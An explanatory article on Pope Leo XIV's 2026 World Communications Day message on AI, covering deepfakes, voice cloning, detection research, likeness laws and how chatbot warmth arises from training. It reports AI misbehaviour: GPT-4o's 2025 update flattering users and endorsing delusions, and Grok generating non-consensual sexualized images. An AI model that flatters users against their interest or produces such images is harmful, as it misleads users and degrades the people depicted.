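# Pope Leo XIV's 2026 World Communications Day message on chatbots, deepfakes and AI

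## What the message is and how to read it

"Preserving Human Voices and Faces" is a message by Pope Leo XIV about artificial intelligence and the media. The Vatican published it on 24 January 2026 for the 60th World Day of Social Communications, the Catholic Church's annual day on the media, which fell on 17 May. In a little over two thousand words, Leo warns that chatbots can shape people's feelings without their noticing and that AI can take over a person's face and voice. He also warns that language models persuade covertly and present what is probable as knowledge, and that a handful of companies control the technology. He wants companies, lawmakers, the media and schools to steer the technology, but does not ask anyone to stop building it.

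Leo, born Robert Prevost, is the first pope from the United States. The cardinals elected him on 8 May 2025, and four days later he spoke about communications to thousands of journalists, as Glatz recounted in *World Communications Day 2025* (2025). Soon after the election he said he wanted to make AI a focus of his papacy, according to CNN's Lamb in *Pope Leo warns of ‘overly affectionate’ AI chatbots*. Leo XIII, pope from 1878 to 1903, had faced the industrial revolution, and *Time* magazine wrote that the new pope took the name partly to respond to the AI revolution. Guzik draws the same parallel in *Pope Leo gives programmatic message on AI in first World Communications Day* and lists Leo's earlier statements on AI. In June 2025, for instance, he told a Rome conference on AI that he worried about its effect on children's intellectual and neurological development. A few days later he reminded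 politicians from dozens of countries that "our personal life has greater value than any algorithm", as Shelton reported in *Pope Leo warns leaders about pitfalls of AI* (2025). The January message was his first for World Communications Day, and his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, followed in May 2026 on the same subject.

### A yearly day on the media

World Communications Day goes back to the Second Vatican Council, the assembly of the world's Catholic bishops that met from 1962 to 1965. In *Inter Mirifica* (1963), a decree on the press, film, radio and television, the bishops asked every diocese to devote one day a year to the subject. Catholics were to learn their responsibilities towards the media, pray, and give money for the Church's own media work. The bishops had cinema and television in mind, but Leo would recognize their worry that a medium's influence can be so great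 that people, "especially if they are unprepared, can scarcely become aware of it".

Paul VI marked the first World Communications Day on 7 May 1967. In *Message of the Holy Father for the World Social Communications Day*, Paul VI (1967) praised the new media, looked forward to worldwide television by satellite, and discussed the pressure that competing appeals put on people's minds. He ended by assigning duties to media professionals, parents, teachers, the young, public authorities and the audience itself. Leo's message has much the same structure but adds platform owners and AI developers to the list. In between, popes wrote about television, cinema, video and even audio cassettes. Glatz finds that all 59 earlier messages had the same purpose, to point out the damage that fast changes in communications can do and to look for the best use of the new tools.

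Vatican Radio's *Message of Pope Benedict XVI on World Communication Day* (2010) describes the customary calendar. The Vatican announces the theme on 29 September, the feast of the archangels Michael, Raphael and Gabriel, because Gabriel is the patron of people who work in radio. It releases the text around 24 January, the feast of Francis de Sales, patron of writers. Most countries celebrate World Communications Day on the Sunday before Pentecost. The gap of several months gives bishops' conferences and dioceses time to prepare their own materials.

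The 2026 message kept to this timetable. The Vatican's media department announced the theme and explained its reasons on 29 September 2025. The Dicastery for Communication's *Theme for the 60th World Day of Social Communications 2026* (2025) covers most of the topics in the later message: misleading content, bias from training data, simulated voices and faces, the weakening of critical thought, monopoly control, and the need to teach AI literacy in schools. Leo had a personal stake in at least one of these, because he was by then the subject of dozens of deepfake videos, as Wooden noted in *Pope’s communications day theme focuses on using media responsibly* (2025).

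The September announcement doesn't mention emotional attachment to chatbots. By January it had become one of Leo's main subjects, and he wanted regulation to deal with it. In November he had met Megan Garcia, an American mother whose teenage son killed himself after becoming involved with a chatbot. That meeting may have prompted the addition, but this is a guess based on the timing.

### How much authority it has

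A World Day message is a lighter document than an encyclical, which is a formal teaching letter from a pope. Catholic World Report's *Why do popes issue papal documents and what are they?* places encyclicals in the pope's "ordinary magisterium", his everyday teaching authority, and stresses that they are more than expressions of his opinion. The Catholic broadcaster EWTN ranks papal documents by weight, with encyclicals near the top and addresses, such as homilies and audience talks, well below. By its form, a message for a yearly day belongs somewhere near the addresses.

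The Second Vatican Council named two tests besides form, which EWTN quotes. They are how often a pope repeats a teaching and his manner of speaking. The message does fairly well on repetition. On 22 May 2026 Leo spoke to a conference named after it. In that address, published by the Holy See Press Office as *Audience with participants in the International Conference “Preserving Human Voices and Faces”* (2026), he cited the message several times, including its line that the challenge is "not technological, but anthropological", and said he hoped the coming encyclical would help to answer that challenge. Scholars also take such messages seriously. *The Catholic Perspective on Social Communication* (2025), a study of John Paul II's teaching, uses the World Day messages as primary sources alongside his encyclicals.

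A second distinction, between doctrine and reflection that binds nobody, matters more for a text about technology. The theologian Richard Gaillardetz points out that even a weighty papal document can mix the two. In his example, *Mulieris Dignitatem*, John Paul II restated the Church's teaching against ordaining women and supported it with a theory of how the sexes complement each other, which Gaillardetz regards as one theological account among many. Leo's message can be sorted in a similar way. It includes the Catholic doctrine that God made human beings in his image, but its statement that chatbots are "surprisingly effective at covert persuasion" is a factual claim about software and its users. Papal authority of any grade does not settle such claims, so a Catholic who doubts this one is disputing a finding rather than a doctrine.

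### The argument in order

Leo opens with faces and voices. He writes that they mark each person as unique and are sacred because they come from God, who made people in his own image and speaks to them. AI systems simulate faces and voices, as well as wisdom, empathy and friendship, so they affect relationships between people, not just the supply of information. Leo therefore calls the challenge anthropological, because people's understanding of what it means to be human is at stake.

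The first headed section, "Do not renounce your ability to think", begins with social media. Leo argues that algorithms designed to maximize engagement reward quick emotion, penalize reflection, and sort people into "bubbles of easy consensus and easy outrage". Uncritical reliance on AI as an all-knowing friend or oracle, he says, makes this worse. He grants that AI can help with communication tasks but thinks people who habitually let it think for them will lose skills. He also objects that AI products threaten to replace human work in the creative industries while using the masterpieces of the past as training material.

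The second part, "To be or to pretend to be", is about simulation and contains most of the message's testable claims. Leo says that people scrolling through a feed can no longer easily tell humans from bots, and that chatbots persuade covertly by adapting to each user. They also imitate feeling and so simulate a relationship, which he calls deceptive, above all for vulnerable people. He warns that someone who replaces friends with such a system ends up in "a world of mirrors" and misses the encounter with people who are different. He then discusses bias in the models, the fabrication of parallel "realities" from real faces and voices, and inaccuracy. He links inaccuracy to a decline in on-the-ground reporting, since unchecked AI output does more harm when fewer journalists are gathering and verifying facts.

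In the third part, "A possible alliance", Leo fears the ability of the few companies behind the technology to influence behavior and even rewrite history, including the Church's. He says the task is "not to stop digital innovation, but rather to guide it". He bases the alliance between people and their tools on responsibility, cooperation and education. Responsibility means that platform heads should look beyond profit, developers should be open about their design principles, lawmakers should protect people from emotional attachment to chatbots, and media companies should label AI-made content and protect authors' work. Cooperation is needed because no sector can do this alone. Education means teaching media, information and AI literacy at every level of schooling and to older and marginalized people.

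*Preserving Human Voices and Faces* has one footnote, to *On the Making of Man* by Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop and theologian. It supports the idea that the human face carries a reflection of divine love. The message's other claims have no footnotes. Leo XIV writes that there has "long been abundant evidence" about engagement algorithms, but he names none of it. This is normal for the genre. Paul VI's 1967 message has four notes, two to a council document and two to papal speeches. Readers who want to check the claims therefore have to look for evidence elsewhere.

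The strength of Leo's claims also depends on his verbs. He often writes that something *can* happen or *threatens* to happen. For example, chatbots "can become hidden architects of our emotional states", and avoiding the effort of thought "threatens to diminish" our skills. A claim of that kind needs some documented cases and a plausible mechanism. Elsewhere he states cause and effect without qualification, as when he writes that engagement algorithms "reduce our ability to listen and think critically, and increase social polarization". Only measured effects on many people would support that much stronger claim.

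### The technical terms

Leo uses technical terms without defining them. A *large language model*, or LLM, is a system that engineers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given some words, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the answer is complete. A model with only this training continues a text but doesn't reliably answer questions, so its developers train it further on sample conversations and ratings of its replies. How warm the model sounds, how readily it agrees and how often it expresses doubt depend heavily on which replies the developers reward in this later training.

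A *chatbot* is any program that holds a conversation. Early ones matched typed phrases to scripted replies. Today's chatbots use an LLM, usually with standing instructions from the company and often with stored notes about the user. A *companion chatbot* is any chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies sell artificial characters for this purpose, but many users confide in an ordinary assistant. Leo never uses the term, but his remarks about affection fit companion chatbots best.

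An *engagement algorithm* is the software that orders a social media feed. For each post, it estimates how likely the user is to click, reply or keep watching, combines these estimates into a score, and puts the highest-scoring posts first. It doesn't have to write anything. Leo moves from feeds to chatbots within a few lines, as if chatbots continued the work of feeds, but the two do different things, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the other.

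A *deepfake* is an image, video or recording that someone has made or altered with AI so that it falsely shows a real person. A cloned voice on the telephone is also a deepfake.

### What changed between the Italian and the English

The Holy See Press Office's official bulletin of 24 January, *Custodire voci e volti umani* (2026), identifies the Italian text as the original and prints French, English, German and Polish translations after it. The English translation is readable and mostly faithful, but it departs from the Italian on several important points.

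| Italian original | Literal English | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| chatbot resi eccessivamente "affettuosi" | chatbots made excessively "affectionate" | chatbots are excessively "affectionate" |
| IA addestrate a catalogare i nostri pensieri | AIs trained to catalogue our thoughts | AI systems that catalog our thoughts |
| è chiesta trasparenza | transparency is asked (of developers) | (developers) are invited to practice transparency |
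| spacciano una probabilità statistica per conoscenza | pass off a statistical probability as knowledge | present statistical probability as knowledge |
| vere e proprie "allucinazioni" | outright "hallucinations" | outright delusions |
| algoritmi biochimici | biochemical algorithms | biochemical formulas |

The first row is the most important. In Italian, Leo warns about chatbots that somebody has *made* too affectionate, so he is criticizing a design choice that not every chatbot has to share. In the official English, all chatbots are excessively affectionate, and the danger follows from that. A company that trained its chatbot to be less affectionate would have met the objection in the Italian but not the one in the English. The French and Polish translators kept "made". The German translator dropped it but wrote of chatbots "that are" overly loving, so the warning still covers only some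 of them.

The second row shows a smaller loss of the same kind. The English leaves out "trained", so it no longer refers to the people who did the training. In the third row, Leo uses an Italian verb for what he asks of developers, and he uses it again in the next paragraph of the message for what he asks of lawmakers. The English says that developers "are invited" to be transparent but that responsibility is "required" of legislators, so English readers will think he asks less of the industry than he does.

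"Hallucination" is the usual technical term for a false statement that a language model presents as fact, and Leo put it in quotation marks as a borrowed term. "Delusions" obscures the reference to this term and suggests a disturbed mind. In the phrase "biochemical algorithms", Leo is denying that human beings are a kind of program, fixed in advance. "Formulas" loses the comparison with computers, which the French, German and Polish versions all keep by using "algorithms".

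Many English readers saw a better translation of the disputed sentence in Lamb's CNN report, which quoted Leo on "chatbots that are made overly 'affectionate'". This wording is close to the Italian. Lamb does not say whose translation it is, and its origin remains unknown. It differs from both the official translation and the unofficial full translation in Exaudi's *World Communications Day* (2026), which has "Overly 'affectionate' chatbots".

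Several English versions were circulating that weekend. Guzik, writing for the Catholic agency OSV News, has "biochemical algorithms, defined in advance", which is nearly word for word from the Italian. Catholic News Service's *Let communication be conducted by real human beings, not AI, pope says* (2026) quotes one sentence twice, first in the official English and later in a different wording. A post from the pope's own X account, reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Pope Leo XIV Fears Our Love for AI Will Leave Us Starving* (2026), asks for faces and voices "to once again speak the person", where the official English has them "speak for people again".

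Lamb, Guzik and Exaudi also use the same phrase, "preserving the integrity of information against its deceptive simulation", which the official translators worded differently. The three may have used a common draft or the same translation software, or translated the same Italian literally. The most likely explanation for CNN's sentence is that Lamb or a colleague worked from the Italian or a provisional English text.

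## Why the message calls faces and voices sacred, and what deepfakes do to them

Leo's complaints about chatbots and deepfakes rest on what he claims about faces and voices at the start of his message. The argument has roughly four steps:

1. Every person has a unique face and voice, and people meet each other through them. The ancients knew this. The Greeks called a person *prósōpon*, "face", and the Latin *persona*, from *per-sonare* ("to sound through"), refers to the voice.
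2. God made people in his own image so that he could converse with them. He spoke through the prophets, and then his Word became flesh, so that people came to know God in the voice and face of Jesus.
3. Faces and voices therefore carry a mark of God's love and are sacred.
4. AI systems that imitate faces and voices therefore intrude on relationships between persons, which is why Leo calls the challenge anthropological.

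The argument's weak point is the move from the third step to the fourth. Even if a face is sacred, it doesn't follow that every copy of it does harm. Catholic churches are full of painted and carved faces, and the Church has formally defended sacred images since the Second Council of Nicaea in 787. Actors also play popes on film, and nobody thinks this violates anyone. Leo needs a further premise to separate harmful imitations from harmless ones, and he has two candidates. He objects that simulation deceives people, and near the end he condemns deepfakes that violate people's privacy and intimacy "without their consent".

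Gregory of Nyssa, the only authority the message cites in a footnote, gives the third step less support than it seems to need. Gregory says the Creator gave us love, which the Italian text from the Holy See Press Office places "sul nostro volto" (on our face) and the official English calls "our feature". In the same chapter, he compares God to a painter who uses virtues as colors, and he denies that divine beauty consists in shape or color. On that view, software that reproduces the shape of someone's face copies nothing of God's image, and any damage it does is to the way people treat and trust one another.

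### Two old words for a person

Leo's derivation of *persona* is ancient. Gellius, in *Noctes Atticae* (1927 translation), reports the Roman scholar Gavius Bassus's explanation that an actor's mask covers the head and leaves a single opening for the voice, making it clearer and more resonant, so the Romans named the mask for the voice "sounding through" it. Bassus had to explain away a mismatch in the vowels, because *persona* has a long *o* and *sonare* a short one. In the World Loanword Database entry *person*, Grant dismisses the derivation as a folk etymology and points to a possible source in Etruscan, the language of Rome's northern neighbors. The dictionary entry in Language Lore's *The Pathos of Everyday Life* (2015) is more cautious, listing the word as "of unknown origin; perhaps a loanword".

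The possible Etruscan source of *persona* is *phersu*, a word painted beside a masked man on a tomb wall at Tarquinia. Scholars still disagree about whether *persona* comes from it. Di Pietro (2023) reports in *The Concept of Person in Roman Law* that Alejandro Guzmán Brito traces *persona* to the Greek *prósōpon*, while Maurice Nédoncelle prefers the Etruscan origin and sees no link between the Greek and Latin words.

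The mask is a bigger problem for Leo than the long *o*. The sixth-century philosopher Boethius, in *A Treatise Against Eutyches and Nestorius*, accepted the connection with sound but explained it by the hollow mask, which makes the voice louder. He thought the Greek word also meant a mask, because actors wore it over their faces and hid them from the audience. Di Pietro quotes a passage from the Roman poet Lucretius that is even less helpful to Leo, because it treats the voice as the opposite of the *persona*. Lucretius writes that when a man is in danger, his true voice comes up from the bottom of his heart, the *persona* is torn off, and reality remains.

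Leo's account of the Greek is better supported, since *prósōpon* meant a face before it meant a mask. *Unmasking the Meaning of Prosopon* (1996), a Saint Louis University dissertation, argues that Gregory of Nyssa used it for a self-aware person, against Karl Barth, Karl Rahner and other theologians who deny that it ever had this meaning. But Leo overstates his case when he writes that the ancient Greeks used the word to define the human person. Nédoncelle thinks the classical Greeks had no concept of the person yet, and they also used *prósōpon* for the front of a ship. In Latin, according to the Gifford Archives lecture *History of the Notion of Personality in General*, *persona* first meant the mask, then the actor's part, then anyone's part in society, but it did not become a general word for a human being in the classical period.

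The argument doesn't depend on the etymology, which is a preacher's illustration. Anyone can see that people know each other by face and voice, and the sacredness comes from the doctrine of creation and the life of Jesus. Boethius himself defined a person as "the individual substance of a rational creature", which mentions neither face nor voice. The mask might have served Leo better as an illustration, since he calls his section on chatbots "To be or to pretend to be".

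### Readers without the faith, and patients without a voice

A reader who rejects the second and third steps can still accept much of the argument. People trust a familiar voice on the telephone before hearing anything they could check, and an impostor with a copy of that voice exploits this trust. People also have an obvious interest in what others seem to see them do. These are good secular reasons to object to deepfakes.

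A reader who doesn't accept that a face is a gift from God mainly loses a reason to object to deepfakes that everyone involved has agreed to. People may not be entitled to sign away a gift from God, whereas their consent settles nearly everything if their faces simply belong to them.

Voice cloning can also restore a person's own voice, which Leo wants to protect. Jennifer Wexton, an American congresswoman with a brain disease that had made her speech hard to understand, addressed the House of Representatives in July 2024 with an AI copy of her earlier voice. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, placed electrodes in the brain of a man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyzes the muscles. Their software turns his attempts to speak into words, spoken in a voice modeled on recordings from before his illness.

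Read literally, Leo's complaint about "simulating human voices" covers both patients. But his closing wish is for faces and voices to "speak for people again", and a cloned voice does this when the person using it chooses the words and listeners know about the software. Leo doesn't discuss the harder cases, where the software also proposes the words or a family keeps using the voice after the person dies.

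### How software copies a voice or a face

To build a voice cloner, developers train a model on recordings of thousands of speakers. The model learns how written words correspond to sounds and how voices differ. The user then supplies a sample of the target's voice. In one common design, the software converts the sample into a list of numbers that captures pitch, timbre and accent, then uses those numbers to generate speech from any typed text. Other systems, much like an LLM, convert sound into short coded units and predict the next unit, continuing the sample as if it were the start of a recording.

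Voice cloning systems are first trained on many other people's speech, so they need only a short recording of the person being copied. In January 2023 Microsoft researchers presented VALL-E, a system trained on 60,000 hours of speech that could imitate a new speaker from a three-second sample. A few minutes of clean audio usually give a better copy. Consumer Reports tested six commercial voice cloners in 2025 and found that four had no meaningful safeguard against copying someone without permission.

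Faces have also become easier to fake. In 2017, the makers of the first deepfakes trained a network on hundreds or thousands of pictures of one person. Many current image generators can work from a single photograph. They start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a written instruction and, for an edit, by the existing photograph. For a fake speech, the easiest method is often to keep real footage and redraw only the mouth to match a new soundtrack.

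Criminals have already made money from deepfakes. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues. Early in 2025 callers who had cloned the voice of Italy's defense minister, Guido Crosetto, persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to send them nearly a million euros.

Leo XIV advises people to protect their photos, face and voice from such uses. This is reasonable advice about security settings, but it offers little protection against a method that needs only one picture or a few seconds of speech, which anyone with a voicemail greeting has already made public.

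### How well people and detectors tell the difference

Leo writes that it is becoming "increasingly difficult to distinguish reality from fiction", and the evidence on voices supports him. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that listeners who heard a real voice and its clone took them for the same person about 80 percent of the time. Listeners correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), Lavan and colleagues found that listeners judged 58 percent of cloned voices to be human, compared with 62 percent of real ones.

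People are no better at spotting fake pictures. Diel and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 studies of human deepfake detection and found average accuracy of about 53 percent for images and 57 percent for video, neither reliably above chance. Generators have improved since these experiments, so viewers today would probably do worse. But people outside a laboratory can also ask who posted a video and whether the event took place, which helps more than looking closely at the mouth.

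Developers train automatic detectors on known real and fake examples, so the detectors tend to miss fakes from newer generators. Social media sites also compress files, which removes some of the traces detectors rely on. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested detectors on fakes that had circulated in 2024. Compared with older test sets, a standard accuracy score for open-source detectors fell by 50 percent for video, 48 percent for audio and 45 percent for images. Commercial detectors did better than open-source ones but worse than human forensic experts. Leo also wants labels on AI-made content, which would help viewers recognize fakes if the people who make them used the labels.

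### The pope's own face

In May 2025, within two weeks of Leo's election, a 36-minute video appeared on YouTube in which he seemed to praise Ibrahim Traoré, the military ruler of Burkina Faso. Catholic News Service reported that the makers had taken footage of his 12 May meeting with journalists, where he gave his first speech on communications, and altered his lips to match AI-generated words. The accent was not his. Full Fact's *Clip of Pope Leo XIV addressing Burkina Faso leader is fake* notes a blur around the mouth, a common sign of poor lip-syncing, but does not say for certain that AI was used, because a voice actor or ordinary editing could have produced the same result.

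The video had at least a million views before YouTube closed the account, according to Catholic News Agency's *Vatican struggles against spread of ‘deepfake’ images of Pope Leo XIV* (2025). In June AFP found dozens of pages with hundreds of invented sermons in English and Spanish (*TikTok, YouTube rack up views of AI-generated Pope sermons*, 2025). By September the Vatican had reported hundreds of accounts, and some of the fakes used the voices of Leo's translators. Most of these videos got no more than a few hundred views, but one about the murder of the American activist Charlie Kirk got more than 445,000 in a week. The Vatican can't know in advance which fakes will spread widely.

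Vatican officials have stopped trying to refute every fake and instead tell people to look for a quotation on the Vatican's own websites: "If it is not there, it is most probably a fake." The rule works well for a pope, because his staff publish nearly everything he says in public, but it doesn't help a private person who has no official record to point to. Fakes can fool even people who know Leo. After AI-made pictures showed him falling down stairs, an acquaintance asked him whether he was all right.

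Around the same time, someone asked Leo to approve an artificial version of himself so that anyone could log on to a website for a personal audience with "the pope". In an interview on 30 July 2025, reported in Catholic News Service's *Pope nixes 'virtual pope' idea, explains concerns about AI* (2025), he recalled his answer: "I'm not going to authorize that." He added that the pope is "high on the list" of people who should not have an avatar. His reasons were that such things create a fake world in which people begin to wonder what is true, and that human life gets its meaning from encounters between people.

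Leo refused even though he could have consented and a clearly labeled website need not have fooled anyone. He objected because a visitor would have had something like a meeting with the pope without meeting anyone. A secular defender of consent would have little reason to object to a labeled avatar, but Leo's objection follows easily from his view that faces and voices exist for encounter.

The fakes continued after the message came out. In February 2026 The Catholic Herald (2026) described a series of YouTube videos, apparently aimed at elderly Catholics, that mixed real pictures of Leo with AI-generated ones. In October surgeons in Rome removed a nodule from his lung (PBS News, *Pope Leo undergoes successful surgery to remove lung nodule, Vatican says*, 2026), and Facebook users then shared AI-made images of him collapsing. *Papst Leo XIV.: Kollaps-Bilder sind KI-Fälschungen* (Wannenmacher,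 2026) explained that the images were fake but the operation and a cancer diagnosis were real. Other fakes appeared to show him in his hospital room, according to Famiglia Cristiana's *Il Papa della Magnifica Humanitas in ospedale* (2026). Such pictures are believable because they draw on real news, which they also give people a reason to doubt.

Some false reports about Leo don't need a copy of his face or voice. IDMO's *La Russia diffonde notizie false sul Papa per screditare i leader europei* (2026) describes three videos from a Russian influence campaign during the autumn's protests in Europe. In one, supposedly from the news agency AFP, striking Muslim pupils attack the pope's motorcade in France and force him to leave early. In the other two, Leo's secretary supposedly calls on President Macron to resign and blames the unrest on Europe's support for the war in Ukraine. The makers used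 the branding of AFP and the *Corriere della Sera*. The report doesn't describe the videos as AI-made, so better deepfake detection would have done little against them.

### The Grok images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of real women and children by removing their clothes, adding bikinis or changing their poses. Grok posted the results publicly. The requests surged after Musk promoted the feature with a picture of himself in a bikini (Belanger, 2026, *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*).

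Two estimates of how many sexualized images Grok had made came out on 22 January 2026, two days before Leo's message. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported at least 1.8 million of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about three million in 11 days, or roughly 190 a minute. It examined a random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). About 23,000 of the three million appeared to show children, according to *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research* (Gilmour, 2026).

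The sample is so large that chance error in the three million figure is tiny. The estimate for children rests on only about 100 sampled images, so chance could move it by around a fifth in either direction. The definition of "sexualized" matters more than chance error. Belanger warns that the total may be too high, because the researchers did not analyze the prompts, so they could not tell whether a photograph was already sexual before Grok edited it. Some people may also have asked for pictures of themselves. Even a much lower total would mean that one product generated hundreds of thousands of sexualized images in under two weeks.

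Many of these images deceived nobody, because they appeared under Grok's name, often in reply to a public request, and viewers could see that a machine had made them. The women were still humiliated, which is a problem for the view that deepfakes are wrong only because they mislead. *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's 2025 document on AI, had already said that an artificial image can do real damage. Leo's claim that a copied face touches the person fits the Grok case better than it fits most fake sermons.

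xAI restricted the feature in January, after the images had spread. Regulators used whatever laws they had. The British communications regulator opened a case under the Online Safety Act, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Probed by UK Over Grok’s Thousands of Sexualized Images* (2026), and the European Union began one under its Digital Services Act. Britain's data protection authority asked whether xAI had mishandled personal data, as reported in Bloomberg's *Elon Musk’s xAI Faces Second UK Probe for Grok Sexualized Images* (2026). In the United States, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI to demand further safeguards.

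### Laws on a person's likeness

The main federal law in the United States is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The Act bans knowingly publishing intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI-made ones, and makes doing so a crime. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. That duty began four months too late to help the victims of Grok, and the Act would not have covered many of the images anyway, because it applies to nudity and sexual acts and generally not to a picture that puts a woman in a bikini. It also punishes people for publishing the images, not for making them. In January 2026 the Senate passed another bill, the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue the people who make sexual deepfakes of them.

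Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object to the 48-hour rule. They argue that a platform that fears a penalty will usually delete material before checking the complaint, and that people can abuse the procedure to remove lawful material they dislike. The criticism of the drafting is fair, but a slower procedure would leave the images up during the days when most people see them.

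No federal statute gives Americans a general right over their voice and face. The NO FAKES bill, which senators from both parties reintroduced in April 2025, would create one. People could license digital replicas of themselves and sue over unauthorized ones, and their heirs could keep the right for a time after death. The bill has exceptions for news, documentary and parody. Some states already have their own rules. Tennessee, home to much of the country music industry, added voices to its likeness law in 2024.

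Denmark's government proposed something similar in June 2025, an amendment to copyright law that would let people demand the removal of realistic imitations of their body, face or voice, with exceptions for parody and satire. The protection would last until 50 years after death. The government originally planned for the change to take effect on 31 March 2026. Copyright is an odd fit because it normally protects works that people create and can sell, whereas Leo thinks of a face as something a person received. A right to license a face also would not stop a willing celebrity from selling the kind of avatar Leo refused.

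Italy chose criminal law instead. Since October 2025, anyone who causes unjust harm by spreading AI-falsified images, video or voices without the person's consent can go to prison for one to five years. The material must be able to mislead people about whether it is genuine. A fake papal sermon could meet that test, but a picture that everyone knows came from Grok might not.

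## How chatbots come to seem affectionate

Leo XIV's central claim about chatbots is that their "dialogic, adaptive, mimetic structure" lets them imitate human feelings and so simulate a relationship. He argues that a chatbot that is affectionate and always available can shape its user's emotions without the user noticing. The three adjectives describe LLMs fairly well, since an LLM answers in turns, bases each reply on the conversation so far, and gets its skill with words from imitating human writing.

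None of this makes a chatbot affectionate by itself, because an LLM can imitate a rude customs officer as easily as a loving friend. Most of the affection comes from choices developers make after the first stage of training. This fits the wording of the Italian text, which describes chatbots as "made" too affectionate.

### Where the warmth comes from

Chatbots are trained on human writing, including love letters, novels, advice columns and forum posts in which strangers comfort one another, so they assign a high probability to comforting words after a sentence about a death or a divorce. Developers can't easily remove this ability, and few would want to, since a model that couldn't recognize grief would also be bad at summarizing novels.

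Developers have much more control over the later training on ratings. The model writes answers to a prompt, people or software rate them, and the developer adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI's ratings cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his sister forgot his birthday, that she obviously doesn't care about him and that he will stop speaking to her. The chatbot could answer, "I'm so sorry. You deserve better, and cutting her off is a brave step." Or it could answer, "I'm sorry, that must have hurt. But people who love you can forget a birthday, so I'd talk to her first." Both answers are kind, but only the first agrees with him. Suppose 60 out of 100 raters prefer the first, perhaps because it feels more supportive.

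*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how training can amplify such a preference. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training on people's ratings.) The developer first fits a scoring model to the raters' choices. In the most common version, the difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other, which here is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Idealized training then multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), where *r* is the answer's score and β is how hard the developer pushes for high scores, and rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. If the model gave the agreeing answer 30 percent of the time before training, it will do so 39 percent of the time afterward when β is 1 and 76 percent when β is 5.

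Real ratings don't always favor agreement. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user leaned towards a wrong answer and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. When they scored the replies with publicly available scoring models, agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Selecting more strictly for high scores made agreement more frequent on those questions and correction more frequent on the rest. However, these questions had right answers, while a rater can't look up whether the sister cares.

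Companies also give chatbots a persona through standing instructions, which can include a name, a life story and a manner of speaking. Replika and Character.AI offer characters for friendship or romance. General assistants have a default style too. In February 2025 OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* gave the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". A persona is the easiest of these things to change, because it takes only a few sentences.

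Memory makes a chatbot's warmth feel personal. An LLM normally retains nothing between conversations, so a chatbot that asks how last week's job interview went is using a stored note. Developers can limit what a chatbot stores or let users switch memory off. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so in general.

A voice adds pitch, pace, laughter and hesitation to a chatbot's words. Some newer models process sound without first turning it into text, so their tone can respond to the user's. Developers choose the voices and how expressive they are, and could make a chatbot sound flat without changing its answers.

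Business goals influence all these choices. Companies test new versions on small groups of users, and in its tests OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If a company keeps whichever version brings people back most often, it may end up with an affectionate chatbot that nobody asked for. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it cares less about how much time people spend than about whether they get done what they came to do, but that it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. A company that sells subscriptions to an artificial girlfriend has a stronger incentive to make its chatbot affectionate, because its customers are paying for affection.

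### The update OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI accidentally showed how fast a chatbot's manner can change. It released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April. ChatGPT began praising virtually any idea, and users reported that it supported even delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI later admitted that ChatGPT had also fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions after the update. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day.

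The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked good alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said more simply that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had warned that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the automated tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. None of those tests measured sycophancy. A critical commentary, *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, argues that thumbs ratings and user trials will inevitably push a model towards sycophancy. This is probably too strong, since Shapira and colleagues found that scores based on human preferences favored correction on most of their questions. But the criticism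 of the trials is fair, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval, and checking it by users' approval was likely to miss sycophancy.

The episode partly supports Leo's phrase "hidden architects". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, and OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected a subtle change. But nobody designed the emotional effect, and users noticed it within days. A smaller change in tone might have gone unnoticed for much longer. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, less than three weeks after Leo's message came out.

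### Warmth, accuracy and what developers can turn down

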